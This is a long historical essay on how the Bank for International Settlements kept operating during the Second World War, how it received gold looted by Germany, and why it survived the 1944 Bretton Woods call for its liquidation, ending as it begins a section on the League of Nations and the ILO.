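The decision is much easier to defend as policy. Full compliance would have obliged Britain to hand over gold for the benefit of a country it was fighting, which it is hard to imagine any belligerent doing. The drafters had chosen the right words, but governments were unlikely to do everything those words required.

The government also changed its mind about the British members of the Bank's board. In May Simon had told the Commons that Norman was not the government's nominee and did not report to it (Hansard, 23 May). In October the French asked Britain to help stop the Bank from transferring any remaining Czechoslovak gold in Amsterdam and Berne to the Reichsbank. On 10 October, after a long and argumentative meeting between Norman and several ministers and officials, the Foreign Office replied that it was prepared to "direct" Norman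 and his colleague Sir Otto Niemeyer to protest if the French directors did the same. Norman had turned down a similar proposal in March.

The new controls had a gap because the gold was in the Bank's name. The Treasury wanted to sort enemy orders from neutral ones but had to rely on the Bank to identify them. On 14 October the Bank moved a Reichsbank account for international postal payments from London to Berne. The account had held about 60 kilograms of gold when the war began, a tiny amount compared with the 23.1 tonnes. BIS's note on its gold operations states that the Bank of England would not have known the underlying owner.

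Britain did not use its new powers to exclude the BIS, but the BIS now needed permission for what it had been entitled to do in June. According to the Bank of England's history, most of the BIS's wartime business in Britain involved moving gold to safer places or completing transactions agreed before the war.

### How the United States treated the Bank

The United States owed the Bank no immunity under the 1930 and 1936 treaties, and before the war it had refused to guarantee the Bank's funds. During the May debate, George Strauss, a Labour member of Parliament, asked whether Norman and Niemeyer had considered moving the Czechoslovak gold to New York, where the American government would have been free to stop Germany from getting it.

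Strauss was right that the absence of immunity could have protected the gold, but only if the American government had acted. It began freezing the assets of occupied countries only in April 1940, starting with those of Norway and Denmark, and added Czechoslovakia in June 1941. So in March 1939 the Reichsbank might well have got the gold out of New York too.

According to BIS, the Bank shipped 116 tonnes of gold on its own account between June 1938 and the end of August 1939, and more than 90 percent of it was bound for New York. This does not include the gold it shipped for central banks. Once its gold was in New York, the Bank depended on the goodwill of the US government, which had promised it nothing.

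That goodwill ended on 14 June 1941, when President Franklin Roosevelt extended the American asset freeze to Switzerland and most of the rest of continental Europe. The United States was not yet at war. The order, printed in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Circular No. 2221* (1941), applied to each listed country and its "nationals", a term that included any organization with its principal place of business there. The Bank was based in Basel, so it counted as Swiss. Moving its office might not have helped, because the order also covered organizations in which listed countries or their nationals together held a quarter of the stock.

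Anyone subject to the freeze needed a licence to transfer credit between banks, make or receive a bank payment, trade foreign exchange or withdraw gold. Applicants filed a sworn form, and the Treasury Secretary's decision was final. Deliberate violators faced a fine of up to $10,000, ten years in prison, or both. Banks and other holders of foreign property also had to report it to the government by 14 July 1941, unless an owner's total was under $1,000. A New York custodian therefore had to disclose the kind of ownership information that Norman had declined to give Simon.

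In July 1942, after the United States had entered the war, the American authorities refused to release $1 million of the Bank's money. The Bank could do little because its arbitration tribunal had no authority over the American Treasury.

### Does a freeze count as a failure of immunity?

A defender of the Bank's immunity could reply that the Bank still owned the property it could not access. The United States left the Bank's ownership intact and released the assets in 1948. Britain approved some transactions throughout the war. Confiscation is much harder to reverse than a loss of access, because the new owner can sell or spend the assets.

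This reply describes what happened well, but it doesn't show that the legal promise was kept. The Bank's charter prohibited restrictions on moving gold and currency as well as seizure and confiscation. Its drafters evidently understood that a bank cannot function if it cannot make payments, even if it still owns its assets. Judged by that text, Britain broke its promise in September 1939, although with some restraint. The American freeze broke no promise because the United States had made none, but it shows how little protection the immunity gave outside the countries that had agreed to it.

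The United States did not confiscate the Bank's property, but immunity was not the reason. No treaty with the Bank prevented confiscation there, and the government chose not to go that far. In Britain, the treaties may have encouraged moderation, as Norman clearly hoped they would. But the Treasury was also anxious to reassure neutral countries, which would have given it a reason to be careful even without a treaty.

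Full respect for the Bank's immunity allowed 23.1 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold to pass to Germany, while a freeze kept a separate holding of 27 tonnes out of German hands. Immunity protected the Bank's freedom to carry out its depositors' orders, which is what depositors normally want, but it did not protect a depositor whose orders were written by an occupying army.

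## How did the Bank stay open during the war and come to hold looted gold?

Britain and the United States restricted what the Bank for International Settlements could do with its property, but neither closed it. It operated throughout the war with Germans, Britons and Italians on the same board, mainly because central bankers on both sides expected to need it afterwards. It came to hold looted gold because it had invested more than half its money in Germany before the war, and the Reichsbank paid much of the interest in gold. Investigators later found that Germany had stolen over a quarter of the new gold it deposited with the Bank.

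### A board whose members were at war

The directors met for the last time in June 1939. When war broke out, they suspended all meetings that would have brought enemies together. According to the BIS, they agreed to settle unavoidable business, such as the annual accounts, by letter.

In October 1939 the governor of the Bank of France proposed occasional meetings of the Bank's directors from neutral countries, who would hold proxies for the others. The British directors, Montagu Norman and Sir Otto Niemeyer, disliked the idea, and in November Niemeyer persuaded the French to drop it. In January 1940 Thomas McKittrick, the Bank's new American president, suggested asking directors each month for written opinions on matters that normally went to the board, and having them visit Basel from time to time. The British and French rejected both ideas, according to the Bank of England's internal history.

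These refusals kept the directors from appearing to confer with the enemy, but they also left a few managers to run the Bank with little supervision. The managers included McKittrick, general manager Roger Auboin and Paul Hechler, a German assistant general manager. A board that still met every month, as it had before the war, could have asked where the Reichsbank was getting its gold.

McKittrick's nationality was useful while the United States was neutral. In February 1941 Hechler told the US Treasury's representative in Berlin that the Bank's officers all wanted to keep him because he maintained their link with America, according to the U.S. State Department's *Preliminary Study on U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold* (1997). That summer McKittrick wanted to go to the United States to explain the Bank's position to the authorities. He dropped the plan after the British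 directors and the Treasury objected that his absence might suggest that people from Berlin and Vichy were running the Bank, which could get it blacklisted.

When the United States entered the war, McKittrick became a citizen of a country at war. Early in 1942 Nazi Party leaders opposed his staying on, although the Reichsbank was willing to keep him. Axis members of the management proposed a compromise, an executive committee of the president and two neutral directors, but the proposal was not adopted.

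McKittrick's term was due to expire at the end of 1942, and in May that year he suggested a different solution, which was to make Ernst Weber chairman of the Bank. Weber was president of the Swiss National Bank, Switzerland's central bank. The chairmanship had been vacant since Niemeyer gave it up in May 1940, and a Belgian vice-chairman had been filling in. Norman feared that a new chairman might stir up political controversy, but the British directors later got the Treasury to agree, on condition that McKittrick remained president. Weber became chairman on 1 December 1942 and nominated McKittrick for another term.

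This arrangement lasted because each side was reluctant to leave the Bank to the other. The Reichsbank wanted a place where central bankers from both sides could talk as soon as the war ended. The British Treasury had similar plans, and in June 1944 it ridiculed the idea that Britain had to cut its connection with the Bank to avoid being "outwitted after the war by the defeated Germans."

### What the neutrality declaration allowed

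On 18 December 1939 the Bank sent its members and correspondents a declaration of neutrality. It promised to carry out only operations that were "above reproach" from the point of view of both belligerents and neutrals. BIS prints the three rules that followed, which in substance were these:

1. The Bank would not carry out a transaction for a belligerent's central bank in the market or currency of a country with which that belligerent was at war.
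2. It would not use its own assets in one belligerent's market to pay that country's enemy. Nor would it hold gold or other assets in its own name for one belligerent in an enemy's market.
3. Before each transaction it would check that neither prohibition applied, in particular by demanding statements from the banks it dealt with.

The British Treasury could not easily tell which of the Bank's assets in London were German. The Bank's promise not to hold assets for one belligerent in an enemy's market addressed this problem, because if the Bank kept it, none of its London assets would be German from then on.

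The rules allowed the Bank to do a great deal of business. They depended on where a transaction took place and whether the countries involved were at war with each other. The Bank could still trade with Germany in neutral Switzerland, handle transactions between Germany and its allies, and collect what Germany owed it. The rules did not require it to ask how a seller had obtained gold.

A sale of gold to Bulgaria, a German ally, shows how this worked. On 13 January 1942 the Bank bought 1,050 kg of gold in Berne from the Reichsbank and sold 1,045 kg to the Bulgarian central bank, which wanted to convert some of its Swiss francs into gold. The Bank sent the bars to Sofia by rail in March, according to the BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* (1997). The deal complied with all three rules because Germany and Bulgaria were not at war with each other or with Switzerland.

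Some of the Bank's dividend payments are harder to reconcile with them. The Bank's shareholders were mostly central banks, several of them in countries that Germany had occupied. From the financial year 1940–41 it blocked the dividends due to Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the three Baltic states. From 1941 to 1944, however, it paid the Dutch central bank's dividend through the Reichsbank, which deducted the same amount from the interest it owed the Bank. The Bank did the same for the central bank of Bohemia-Moravia, the occupied Czech lands.

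The Dutch government in exile was still at war with Germany, so the Bank was using its claim on Germany to pay an institution from an enemy country, which the second rule appears to forbid. One could argue that the central bank in occupied Amsterdam was no longer an enemy institution from Germany's point of view, but then the Bank had no obvious reason to treat Norway differently. Whatever the legal position, the Bank was relying on the occupier to pass the money on.

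### Why Germany kept paying

The Bank had invested heavily in Germany in the early 1930s under the Young Plan, the 1930 settlement of German reparations. It mainly held German Treasury bills and short-term bonds of the German post office and railways. In September 1939 these investments came to 294 million Swiss gold francs, the Bank's unit of account (about $96 million at the time), out of total resources of 509 million francs.

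The Bank badly needed the interest. In 1943 the Reichsbank paid it 2,247 kg of gold, worth about 7.7 million gold francs, while a full year's dividend to the Bank's shareholders cost 7.5 million. Even with this income, the Bank had to cut its dividend from 1942 and eventually used up its dividend reserve. Refusing German gold would have meant giving up much of its remaining income. This gave the managers a strong reason not to look for evidence of looting, though it doesn't prove that they ignored any.

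Germany's motive is less obvious. Andrew Crockett, who headed the Bank in the 1990s, found it strange that a country at war went on paying debts connected with reparations for the previous war, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mystery of Nazi Gold Lingers*. Germany probably kept paying largely because the Reichsbank hoped the Bank would serve as a meeting place after the war. The Bank was also useful during the war because it handled German payments to foreign railways and postal services. The interest also cost Germany less to the extent that it paid with other countries' gold.

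The Reichsbank paid the interest in Swiss francs until March 1940. It then used gold for some payments in the spring of 1940 and October 1941, and for all of them from January 1943 to March 1945. According to the BIS, the Reichsbank first transferred bars from its own account at the Swiss National Bank in Berne to an account it held with the BIS, whose gold was in the same depot. It then sold the BIS enough gold to cover the interest due, and the BIS kept the purchase price as payment.

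By 1943 this had become routine. From February of that year until June 1944, the Reichsbank made two payments in most months, each of 102 kg of gold worth 289,750 Reichsmarks. Over the same period, it mostly deposited new gold in batches of about 200 kg, roughly enough to cover a month's interest.

The Reichsbank made its last deposit on 12 April 1945, less than a month before Germany surrendered. It set aside 34 gold bars and 31 cases of gold coins for the Bank at the Reichsbank branch in Konstanz, on the German side of the Swiss border, as an advance on the interest for 1945. The Swiss authorities refused to let the gold into the country. This is hard to reconcile with Switzerland's promise in the Bank's charter not to restrict the movement of the Bank's gold. The consignment, about 1,526 kg, stayed in Konstanz until after the war.

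### Where the gold went

The Bank's records cover all the gold that passed through the Reichsbank's accounts there from September 1939 to May 1945. The amounts below are in rounded kilograms of fine gold.

| Gold credited to the Reichsbank | kg | Gold debited from the Reichsbank | kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deposits by the Reichsbank | 13,542 | Interest paid to the BIS | 7,792 |
| Bought from the BIS | 5,480 | Withdrawn by the Reichsbank | 5,809 |
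| Already held when war began | 1,862 | Payments to Yugoslav railways | 4,656 |
| Exchanged between depots | 500 | Postal payments | 1,362 |
| Postal receipts | 89 | Other sales to the BIS | 1,350 |
| | | Exchanged between depots | 503 |
| **Total** | **21,472** | **Total** | **21,472** |

The total overstates how much gold Germany brought to the Bank because it includes gold the Bank had sold to the Reichsbank, so the new deposits are the relevant figure for tracing loot. In 1997 the accountants Coopers & Lybrand checked the transactions against the Bank's books and found none missing, but they did not examine the Bank's currency dealings with Germany.

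More than half of the new deposits went to interest payments, counting the gold in Konstanz. The railway payments went to the National Bank of Yugoslavia between June 1940 and March 1941, the month before Germany invaded the country. The postal payments settled accounts between national post offices, and over 70 percent of them went to Hungary.

During the war the Bank bought about 71 tonnes of gold from sixteen institutions, including 15.8 tonnes from Italy's central bank, 11.7 from France's and 9.1 from Germany's Reichsbank. Most of the Italian gold repaid the Bank's pre-war investments in Italy.

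The accounts record how much gold moved, but not always which bars. A depositor with an earmarked account had a right to the same bars it had deposited. With a sight account, the Bank owed the depositor a certain weight of gold and could deliver any bars of the same type. From September 1940 the Reichsbank put all its new deposits in Berne into a sight account. The Bank could therefore use German bars for other customers, and after the war it had to search its lists to find out where each one had gone.

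Eight gold bars weighing almost exactly 100 kg are fairly easy to trace. On 14 February 1940 the Reichsbank moved them from its own account in Berne to an earmarked account with the BIS. On 13 March it sold them to the BIS for 490,980 Swiss francs, which the BIS kept as interest. On 27 November they left Berne by lorry with 56 other bars. The lorry drove through unoccupied France and Spain and reached Lisbon on 16 December, and two ships took the consignment to New York. On 10 February 1941, when all 64 bars were in New York, the BIS sold them to the Portuguese central bank.

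Within a year, the eight bars had passed from Germany's central bank to Portugal's, and they were now in the United States. Every step complied with the neutrality rules because Switzerland, Portugal and the United States were all neutral at the time. The eight bars cannot have come from the Dutch or Belgian central banks, because Germany did not invade those countries until May 1940. But 14 of the other bars on the lorry had reached the Bank that September, so they could have come from either country.

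### How the mint disguised stolen gold

Gold bars carry marks that help to identify them, so a buyer might have recognized a bar taken from the Belgian or Dutch central bank. The Reichsbank had the Prussian mint in Berlin melt down stolen gold and cast new bars, many of them stamped with pre-war dates. A buyer who saw a bar marked 1937 would assume that Germany had owned the gold before the war.

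The dates on the bars that reached the Bank changed during 1943. From March to June the Reichsbank deposited 76 bars, all marked 1942. From August 1943 until the end of 1944 it deposited another 326, and all those with a recorded date were marked with years from 1934 to 1939. Some of these dates may have been genuine, since Germany did own gold before the war, but the sudden shift to earlier dates is odd.

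The disguise failed because the Germans kept good records. Allied forces captured documents from the Reichsbank and the mint, and investigators used them to examine the origin of the gold that the Bank had received. They identified 3,738 kg as looted:

- 2,094 kg from the central bank of the Netherlands
- 1,607 kg from that of Belgium
- 37 kg from that of Italy

The Bank handed over 3,740 kg under a settlement with the Allies in 1948.

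The U.S. State Department's study gives a much higher figure, stating that the Bank acknowledged receiving 13,542 kg "of looted monetary gold" and still had 3,893 kg of it at the end of the war. The study cites a draft of the Bank's own note, but in that draft these figures cover all the new gold from the Reichsbank, whatever its origin. This is evidently a misreading, and the same chapter later gives the correct breakdown of the looted gold by country. The study also calls Germany the Bank's largest creditor, when Germany was the Bank's debtor.

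Yet the remaining 9,804 kg cannot be assumed to be clean. The investigators counted only gold that they could trace to central banks, and the Nazis also robbed many other people and institutions. Gold is also interchangeable. If the Reichsbank paid the Bank with bars it had owned since 1932, it could do so partly because it had stolen gold to spend elsewhere. The 3,738 kg is the best available figure for how much of the gold Germany had looted from central banks, but it understates how much the Bank's income depended on looting.

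### Did gold taken from individuals reach the Bank?

The SS seized jewellery, coins and dental gold from people in ghettos, camps and killing centres. An SS captain, Bruno Melmer, delivered some of it to the Reichsbank. *Switzerland and Gold Transactions in the Second World War* (James and Tanner, 1998), an interim report for a Swiss commission of historians, puts the value of this "victim gold" at a minimum of $2.9 million. That figure covers only Melmer's deliveries and excludes whatever civilian agencies took.

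American investigators concluded that the Germans had melted part of the SS gold together with Dutch gold and sent the bars to the Reichsbank's depot at the Swiss National Bank in Berne. All of the Reichsbank's wartime deposits with the BIS in Berne came through its account at the Swiss National Bank. More than half of the looted gold that investigators traced to the BIS was Dutch.

It is therefore quite possible, but not proven, that the Bank received gold taken from murdered people. The Reichsbank also sold large amounts of gold to the Swiss National Bank, and the mixed bars may have gone there instead. Settling the question would require matching the mint's record of a mixed bar to a bar on the BIS's lists. The Allied commission to which the Bank returned gold dealt only with monetary gold, meaning the reserves of central banks. James and Tanner criticize that approach for putting states'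 claims ahead of those of individual victims.

### What did the managers know?

In December 1945 the External Assets Branch of the US military government in Germany found, in a preliminary assessment, that the Bank had accepted looted gold, passed financial intelligence to the Reichsbank and helped it save assets that neutral countries might have blocked. The Bank had also kept paying dividends to occupied countries, although the Nazis were certain to confiscate the payments. The branch concluded that Axis interests dominated the Bank.

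The Bank's critics were right about the looted gold, and the Bank's own account of its dividends partly supports them, although the Bank had blocked the payments to six central banks. Their charge that the Axis dominated the Bank is much weaker. Nazi Party leaders failed to remove McKittrick, while British objections stopped board meetings and his trip to America. McKittrick also gave the Allies information. In June 1942, the American minister in Bern sent an official to Basel to ask him about reports that the Axis was shipping Portuguese currency to Latin America. Germany's real hold over the Bank was financial, because the Bank relied so heavily on interest payments from Germany.

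A Federal Reserve study of June 1947 was far more favourable. It concluded that nobody had proved the charge of deliberate collaboration and recommended keeping the Bank as a convenient meeting place for European central bankers. As a central bank itself, the Federal Reserve may have been inclined to sympathize. The US Treasury had wanted to liquidate the Bank since 1944 and had good reason to emphasize the worst evidence. The Federal Reserve's point about proof is still fair, because receiving stolen gold does not prove that the Bank knew it was stolen, and the false dates would have deceived an honest buyer too.

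But the managers had reasons to be suspicious. The stamps on the bars that arrived in the spring of 1943 showed that Germany had cast them during the war. In February 1944 an Allied declaration warned neutral countries against taking German gold. The Bank later accepted about 2.6 tonnes more in Berne, as well as the consignment in Konstanz.

The most telling evidence about McKittrick is his answer to a US Treasury official who asked him in February 1945 where the looted Belgian gold was. He said it was still in the Reichsbank's vaults, but by then the Bank had received much or all of the 1.6 tonnes of Belgian gold that investigators later identified. McKittrick may have been lying, or he may have believed what the Germans told him. In the same conversation he said that he dealt with senior Reichsbank officials whom he considered cool towards the Nazi regime. Even if he believed them, the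 question was not new to him, and he should have known that the Reichsbank's word was poor evidence.

In late 1943, according to James and Tanner's report, the directors of the Swiss National Bank discussed gold confiscated from deported Jews. Weber was then president of that bank and chairman of the BIS. The report found no sign that decision-makers at the Swiss National Bank knew they were receiving bars containing such gold. But the discussion makes it difficult to argue that a Swiss central banker could not have imagined looting at the time.

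The Bank of England could have pressed the managers for answers, but it tended to trust them. The historian Neville Wylie found in *Gold looting by Germany was ignored* that the Bank of England repeatedly dismissed evidence of misconduct as hearsay. In a June 1944 report, it said it would be "incredible" for the BIS to "risk taking tainted gold". That month the Reichsbank deposited another 34 bars, all marked 1935.

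Wylie's quotations are more useful than his figures. He writes that the Nazis sold the BIS gold worth 428 million Swiss francs, but the BIS's recorded purchases from the Reichsbank come to about 45 million at the price it paid in 1940. He also faults the Bank of England for accepting the BIS's assurance in 1942 that it had sent only 3.3 tons of gold to Portugal, when post-war investigators put the amount at 20 tons. The BIS's records show that it sent 3.4 tonnes there in the last three months of 1941, and about 5 tonnes from Berne to Lisbon during the whole war. The 20-ton figure may include gold that other institutions sent.

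On this evidence, the managers were at least negligent. They knew that Germany had seized other countries' reserves, they kept taking its gold after a public warning, and they had a financial interest in not asking where the gold came from. Proof that they knew particular bars were stolen would have to come from their own papers. An archive guide by BIS (1998) lists Hechler's correspondence with the Reichsbank and a microfilm of McKittrick's papers, whose originals are at Harvard. The Bank's file on looted gold is less likely to contain such proof, because its staff compiled most of it between 1945 and 1948, when they already knew what the Allies were looking for.

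## Why was the Bank not liquidated after the Bretton Woods vote?

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods to design the postwar monetary system. They agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and recommended liquidating the Bank for International Settlements "at the earliest possible moment". The Bank's immunity under Article 10 of its charter stopped governments from seizing its property, but it did not stop the Bank's own members from closing it. They never did, partly because the government that most wanted to close it had no vote, and partly because the central banks that had votes wanted to keep it.

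### What the conference decided

The proposal to liquidate the Bank came from Norway, whose government was in exile in London. *Monetary Conference*, a newspaper report from July 1944, described demands for early liquidation and for a United Nations commission to investigate the Bank's wartime transactions. The conference adopted the call for liquidation but dropped the commission.

The Americans disagreed among themselves. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau wanted to liquidate the Bank at once. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, wanted it to continue until the war was over, and the economist John Maynard Keynes and the rest of the British delegation supported him. According to the American government study *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, the final wording suited Acheson because it set no date for liquidation. Keynes's own opinion of the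 Bank is less clear. Wrenn's master's thesis, *The Bank for International Settlements* (2022), cites the historian Gianni Toniolo's view that Keynes was both for and against liquidation.

Harry Dexter White, the Treasury official who led the planning of the Fund, was the Bank's fiercest opponent. *Are international organizations like the Bank for International Settlements unable to die?* (Bernholz, 2009) quotes a confidential report by a Swiss observer, who thought White was behind the Norwegian proposal and had a "fanatical hatred" of the Bank. According to the observer, White's group also proposed barring any country from joining the Fund while it maintained relations with the Bank, but a majority defeated this after "furious debates".

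The defeat of White's clause probably mattered more than the resolution. The clause would have forced every European government to choose between the Bank and the Fund, and few could realistically have stayed out of the Fund. Bernholz's abstract states that the United States made the Bank's dissolution a precondition for joining the Fund, but his evidence shows only that White's group tried to make it one.

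The observer still expected the Bank to close. Ernst Weber, the Bank's chairman, may have expected the same. Later that July he asked his colleagues at the Swiss National Bank whether he should resign the chairmanship, and they advised him to stay.

### Who could close the Bank?

The conference had no authority over the Bank, so it could only recommend liquidation. Bernholz writes that closing the Bank required a three-quarters majority at its General Meeting, where the member central banks vote. The economist Edwin Truman, whom Wrenn quotes, instead writes that governments dropped the matter because liquidation would have required another treaty and because central banks pressed them not to dissolve "their club".

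These accounts probably describe two different ways to liquidate the Bank. The central banks could have wound it up under its own statutes, or governments could have ended the arrangements they had made in 1930. The second way was awkward in 1944 because Switzerland had promised not to repeal the Bank's charter without the consent of six governments, and three of those, Germany, Italy and Japan, were not at Bretton Woods.

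The United States could not use either route alone because it had not signed the Bank's treaties, and the Federal Reserve had never taken the board seat that the statutes offered it. The American government therefore had to persuade the Europeans, above all the British.

### Rival or collaborator?

Supporters of liquidation complained that the Bank had helped Germany and that it would compete with the new institutions. The Bank's own history mentions only the second complaint. According to BIS, the conference considered that the Bank would have no useful role once the Fund and the World Bank were operating. This explanation is less embarrassing, and the Bank may have chosen it for that reason.

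However, an American document partly supports the Bank. *Bank for International Settlements* is a secret staff draft written between late 1947 and the spring of 1948 for the National Advisory Council, which coordinated American policy on international finance. The staff wrote that the conference had acted partly because delegates expected the Bank to be a "serious competitor" with no useful purpose of its own, and partly because "some representatives" had seen signs of collaboration with Germany. The Swiss observer likewise traced White's hostility to suggestions that the Bank could take the World Bank's place.

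But rivalry does not explain why Norway wanted an investigation, which would have been pointless if duplication were the only problem. The report reproduced by CVCE (2003), an online archive of European history, also shows that the conference committee presented the resolution under the heading "Enemy Assets, Looted Property, and Related Matters". Both motives were real, though rivalry seems to have mattered more to White, while the Bank's conduct gave delegates with no stake in his plans a reason to vote with him.

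After the vote, the case against the Bank's wartime conduct became much stronger, while the fear of competition faded. In June 1945 the US Treasury collected evidence in occupied Germany that the Bank had received resmelted looted gold. By the time of the staff draft, neither the Fund nor the World Bank expected the Bank to compete with it, and both thought it might be of some use to them. The staff called the charge of collaboration "contentious" and not necessarily important for policy under the new conditions. If wartime conduct had been the decisive motive, American pressure should have grown as the evidence did.

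### Three years of unanswered pressure

Soon after the conference, Morgenthau wrote to the countries that had adopted the resolution and asked them to carry it out. He and his two successors, Fred Vinson and John Snyder, then wrote repeatedly to the British to propose talks. The American staff later judged the results "practically nil". Britain once tentatively agreed that the Fund and the World Bank should take over part of the Bank, but never confirmed the decision.

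The British government was also divided. Hugh Dalton, who became Chancellor of the Exchequer in July 1945, wrote on a Treasury memorandum, "But why don't we liquidate the BIS?" He disliked its association with the days of Montagu Norman and Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the Reichsbank for much of the 1930s. His officials preferred to wait. Wrenn, again following Toniolo, reports that they feared the Bank of England would lose money.

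Personnel changes also helped the Bank. President Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Morgenthau left office in July, a week after asking the British for their position and receiving no answer. But these changes can explain only part of the American failure, because Vinson took up the campaign and Treasury officials were still urging talks with Britain in May 1946.

The Americans had trouble even getting access to the Bank's files. General Lucius Clay, of the US military government in Germany, recommended demanding that the Bank let experts inspect its gold, books and records. In October 1945 McKittrick, the Bank's president, told an American official that the Bank would not hand over its records but would check any list of looted bars against them. He then promised to cooperate, but still did not offer access to internal records. The Bank's charter had no article protecting its archives, but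 they were in Basel, Switzerland, where Clay had no authority.

The Bank later opened its books to the Allied gold commission. In 1946, after the Bank of France had traced the looted Belgian gold to it, the Bank offered to pay France $1.6 million. Officials at the US Treasury and State Department were reluctant to let France accept. They wanted the claim to go through the joint Allied programme and worried that a private settlement would make the Bank look innocent and weaken the case for liquidation. Some Treasury officials suggested that, if liquidation proved impossible, a campaign of harassment could use claims over Italian gold and the dividends the Bank had paid into German hands. The Swiss National Bank advised the Bank not to return any gold, presumably to avoid a precedent.

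### The settlement of May 1948

The Bank finally settled because it needed its American assets, which the United States had frozen in 1941. In February 1948 Auboin, the Bank's general manager, told the US Treasury's representative in Bern that the Bank had accepted the looted gold "involuntarily". The Bank wanted to return the gold to induce the Americans to release its assets. On 29 April Treasury officials told the Bank's negotiators that they would release the assets if the two sides resolved the gold question satisfactorily.

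The Treasury's opening terms were considerably harsher than those it accepted two weeks later.

| Issue | Treasury's proposal in April | Settlement of 13 May |
|---|---|---|
| Gold to return | 3,705 kg | 3,740 kg |
| The 1,526 kg that the Reichsbank had set aside in Konstanz | The Bank gives up its claim | The Allies release it to the Bank |
| Further claims over looted gold | Allowed for another year | Waived |

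The Treasury first accepted a State Department proposal to leave the Konstanz gold for later negotiation. Then, on 13 May, the Bank exchanged letters with representatives of the United States, Britain and France in Washington. The Bank agreed to return slightly more gold than the Treasury had first asked for, but because it kept the Konstanz gold, it ended up with almost 1.5 tonnes more than under the April terms. The three governments waived all claims over looted gold that Germany had transferred to the Bank. They did so for themselves, the other signatories of the 1946 Paris agreement on reparations, and those countries' central banks. They did not claim to act for individuals whose gold the Nazis had stolen.

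On 24 June the Bank delivered the 3,740 kg in London, according to BIS. About 2,786 kg of this was in Reichsbank bars that the Bank still held, including 34 bars from Konstanz. The rest came from the Bank's own gold at the Bank of England. In September the Bank sold the 155,000 gold coins from Konstanz. West Germany later compensated the Bank for the gold it had returned.

The State Department announced that the Bank had "inadvertently acquired" the looted gold. Two years earlier, American officials had delayed a French settlement because it might give that impression.

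The bargain shows how a government can get around an immunity without breaching it. When the talks began, 198 of the bars that the Bank later returned were in Berne, where the charter protected them from seizure and American officials could not reach them. The Bank's assets in the United States had no such protection. Washington used its control over those assets to obtain the bars in Berne, which the Bank agreed to hand over. The freeze was also little burden to the American government, whereas the Bank had been short of income for years.

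In this case the leverage served a good cause, since the gold belonged to central banks that Germany had robbed, but it would have worked equally well for a worse demand. An organization with assets in several countries is less independent the more it needs the assets held in the least friendly one.

The campaign to liquidate the Bank had largely failed before negotiators met to discuss the gold. The staff draft recommended dropping liquidation mainly because the other governments no longer wanted it, and treated the release of the assets as a separate matter for the Treasury. It also noted that the Bank seemed willing to compensate the Allies, which must have made liquidation easier to drop. Bernholz, by contrast, suggests that governments accepted the Bank's continued existence only after it agreed to return the gold, and Wrenn describes a similar trade. The settlement secured the release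 of the assets and ended the claims. Governments never formally revoked the Bretton Woods resolution.

### Why the Bank survived

Bernholz lists eleven reasons why international organizations tend to survive. Some concern the people involved, such as well-paid staff who want to keep their jobs and central bankers who enjoy the meetings. The four that matter most here are a rule that makes dissolution difficult, an income of its own, a broad mandate and powerful users. He finds that all eleven apply to the Bank, which makes it a poor test of his theory because it is hard to tell which ones explain its survival. International organizations also cease to exist more often than the title of his article implies. Still, one can check each reason against what happened after 1944.

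The dissolution rule obstructed the Americans, but nobody tested it in a vote. It would not have protected the Bank if enough of its members had wanted to close it.

The Bank's own income gave it only limited protection. It did not depend on government contributions, so the United States could not deprive it of funds by withholding them. But the German interest payments stopped when Germany collapsed, and in 1945–46 the Bank made the only loss of its first eight decades. It relied on the assets it had accumulated to survive the most dangerous period, even though some of them were frozen.

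The Bank's broad mandate mattered more. Reparations ended in the early 1930s, but the founders had also given the Bank the general purpose of providing "additional facilities for the international movement of funds". The board could change many of the Bank's rules itself. When European governments needed an institution to administer payments after the war, the Bank could do this without a new treaty.

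The Bank began acting as agent for European payments in November 1947, when France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to offset debts among themselves. They were short of gold and dollars, and until then each pair of countries had mostly needed to balance its trade separately. Each country reported its balances with the others to the Bank every month so the Bank could find debts that cancelled out. If France owed Belgium 10 million, Belgium owed Italy 10 million and Italy owed France 10 million, all three debts could be cancelled without anyone paying. In 1950 eighteen countries set up a larger scheme, the European Payments Union, and again chose the Bank as agent, despite initial opposition from the United States and the Fund.

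The payments work came too late to have caused the change of mood toward the Bank. In May 1947, six months before the first payments agreement, Auboin and Maurice Frère, the Belgian central banker who then chaired the Bank's board, returned from Washington and reported that "Bretton Woods circles" would no longer press for liquidation. The Bank's supporters had kept it open long enough for the payments work to make it useful again, and the American staff cited the first scheme as evidence that Europe no longer intended to close it.

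The BIS's supporters were mainly central banks. The BIS, which is not a neutral source, credits European central bankers with having "successfully lobbied" for it, but the American staff on the losing side reached much the same conclusion. The Bank of England persuaded the British Treasury to keep postponing a decision. The central banks of France, Belgium and the Netherlands also wanted to keep the BIS, as did the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, although it was not a member. Switzerland, the host country, was less committed than Bernholz's theory predicts. In 1944 a committee overseeing the Swiss National Bank heard that it had no special reason to oppose the BIS's abolition.

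Legal protection kept the United States from closing the Bank in 1944 or 1945, when Morgenthau would have done so and the Bank had little to offer anyone. That gave the Bank about three more years, and the central banks did not close it themselves in that time because they found it useful, or at first expected to. Its usefulness mattered more than its legal protection, because the same rules would have let the members dissolve the Bank if they had agreed with Morgenthau. Without the rules, though, the Bank would probably not have lasted long enough to prove useful.

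## How did the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization survive after 1940?

Unlike the Bank for International Settlements, which had its own income and a charter that mentioned war, the League of Nations depended on its members' contributions and had a Covenant that did not mention wartime immunity. From June 1940, Axis or Axis-friendly territory surrounded Geneva on three sides. Yet the League lasted until 1946, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a largely independent part of the League system that promotes better working conditions, still exists. The most serious threat to the League in the summer of 1940 came from its own Secretary-General, and immunity could not protect it from him. Both organizations survived by moving staff to other countries, and the League also kept its money out of Switzerland. The US government promised no special status to the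 staff who moved to the United States, while Canada offered the ILO full independence.

### The crisis of summer 1940

The League had prepared for a war in which its members could not meet. In 1938 its Assembly gave its administrative and financial powers to the Secretary-General and the Supervisory Commission, a small committee that oversaw the budget. In 1939, according to the historian Jane Mumby, the two also received the equivalent powers of the Council, the League's smaller political body. This let the League operate legally without its members meeting, but it also gave a great deal of power to Joseph Avenol, a French economist who had been Secretary-General since 1933.

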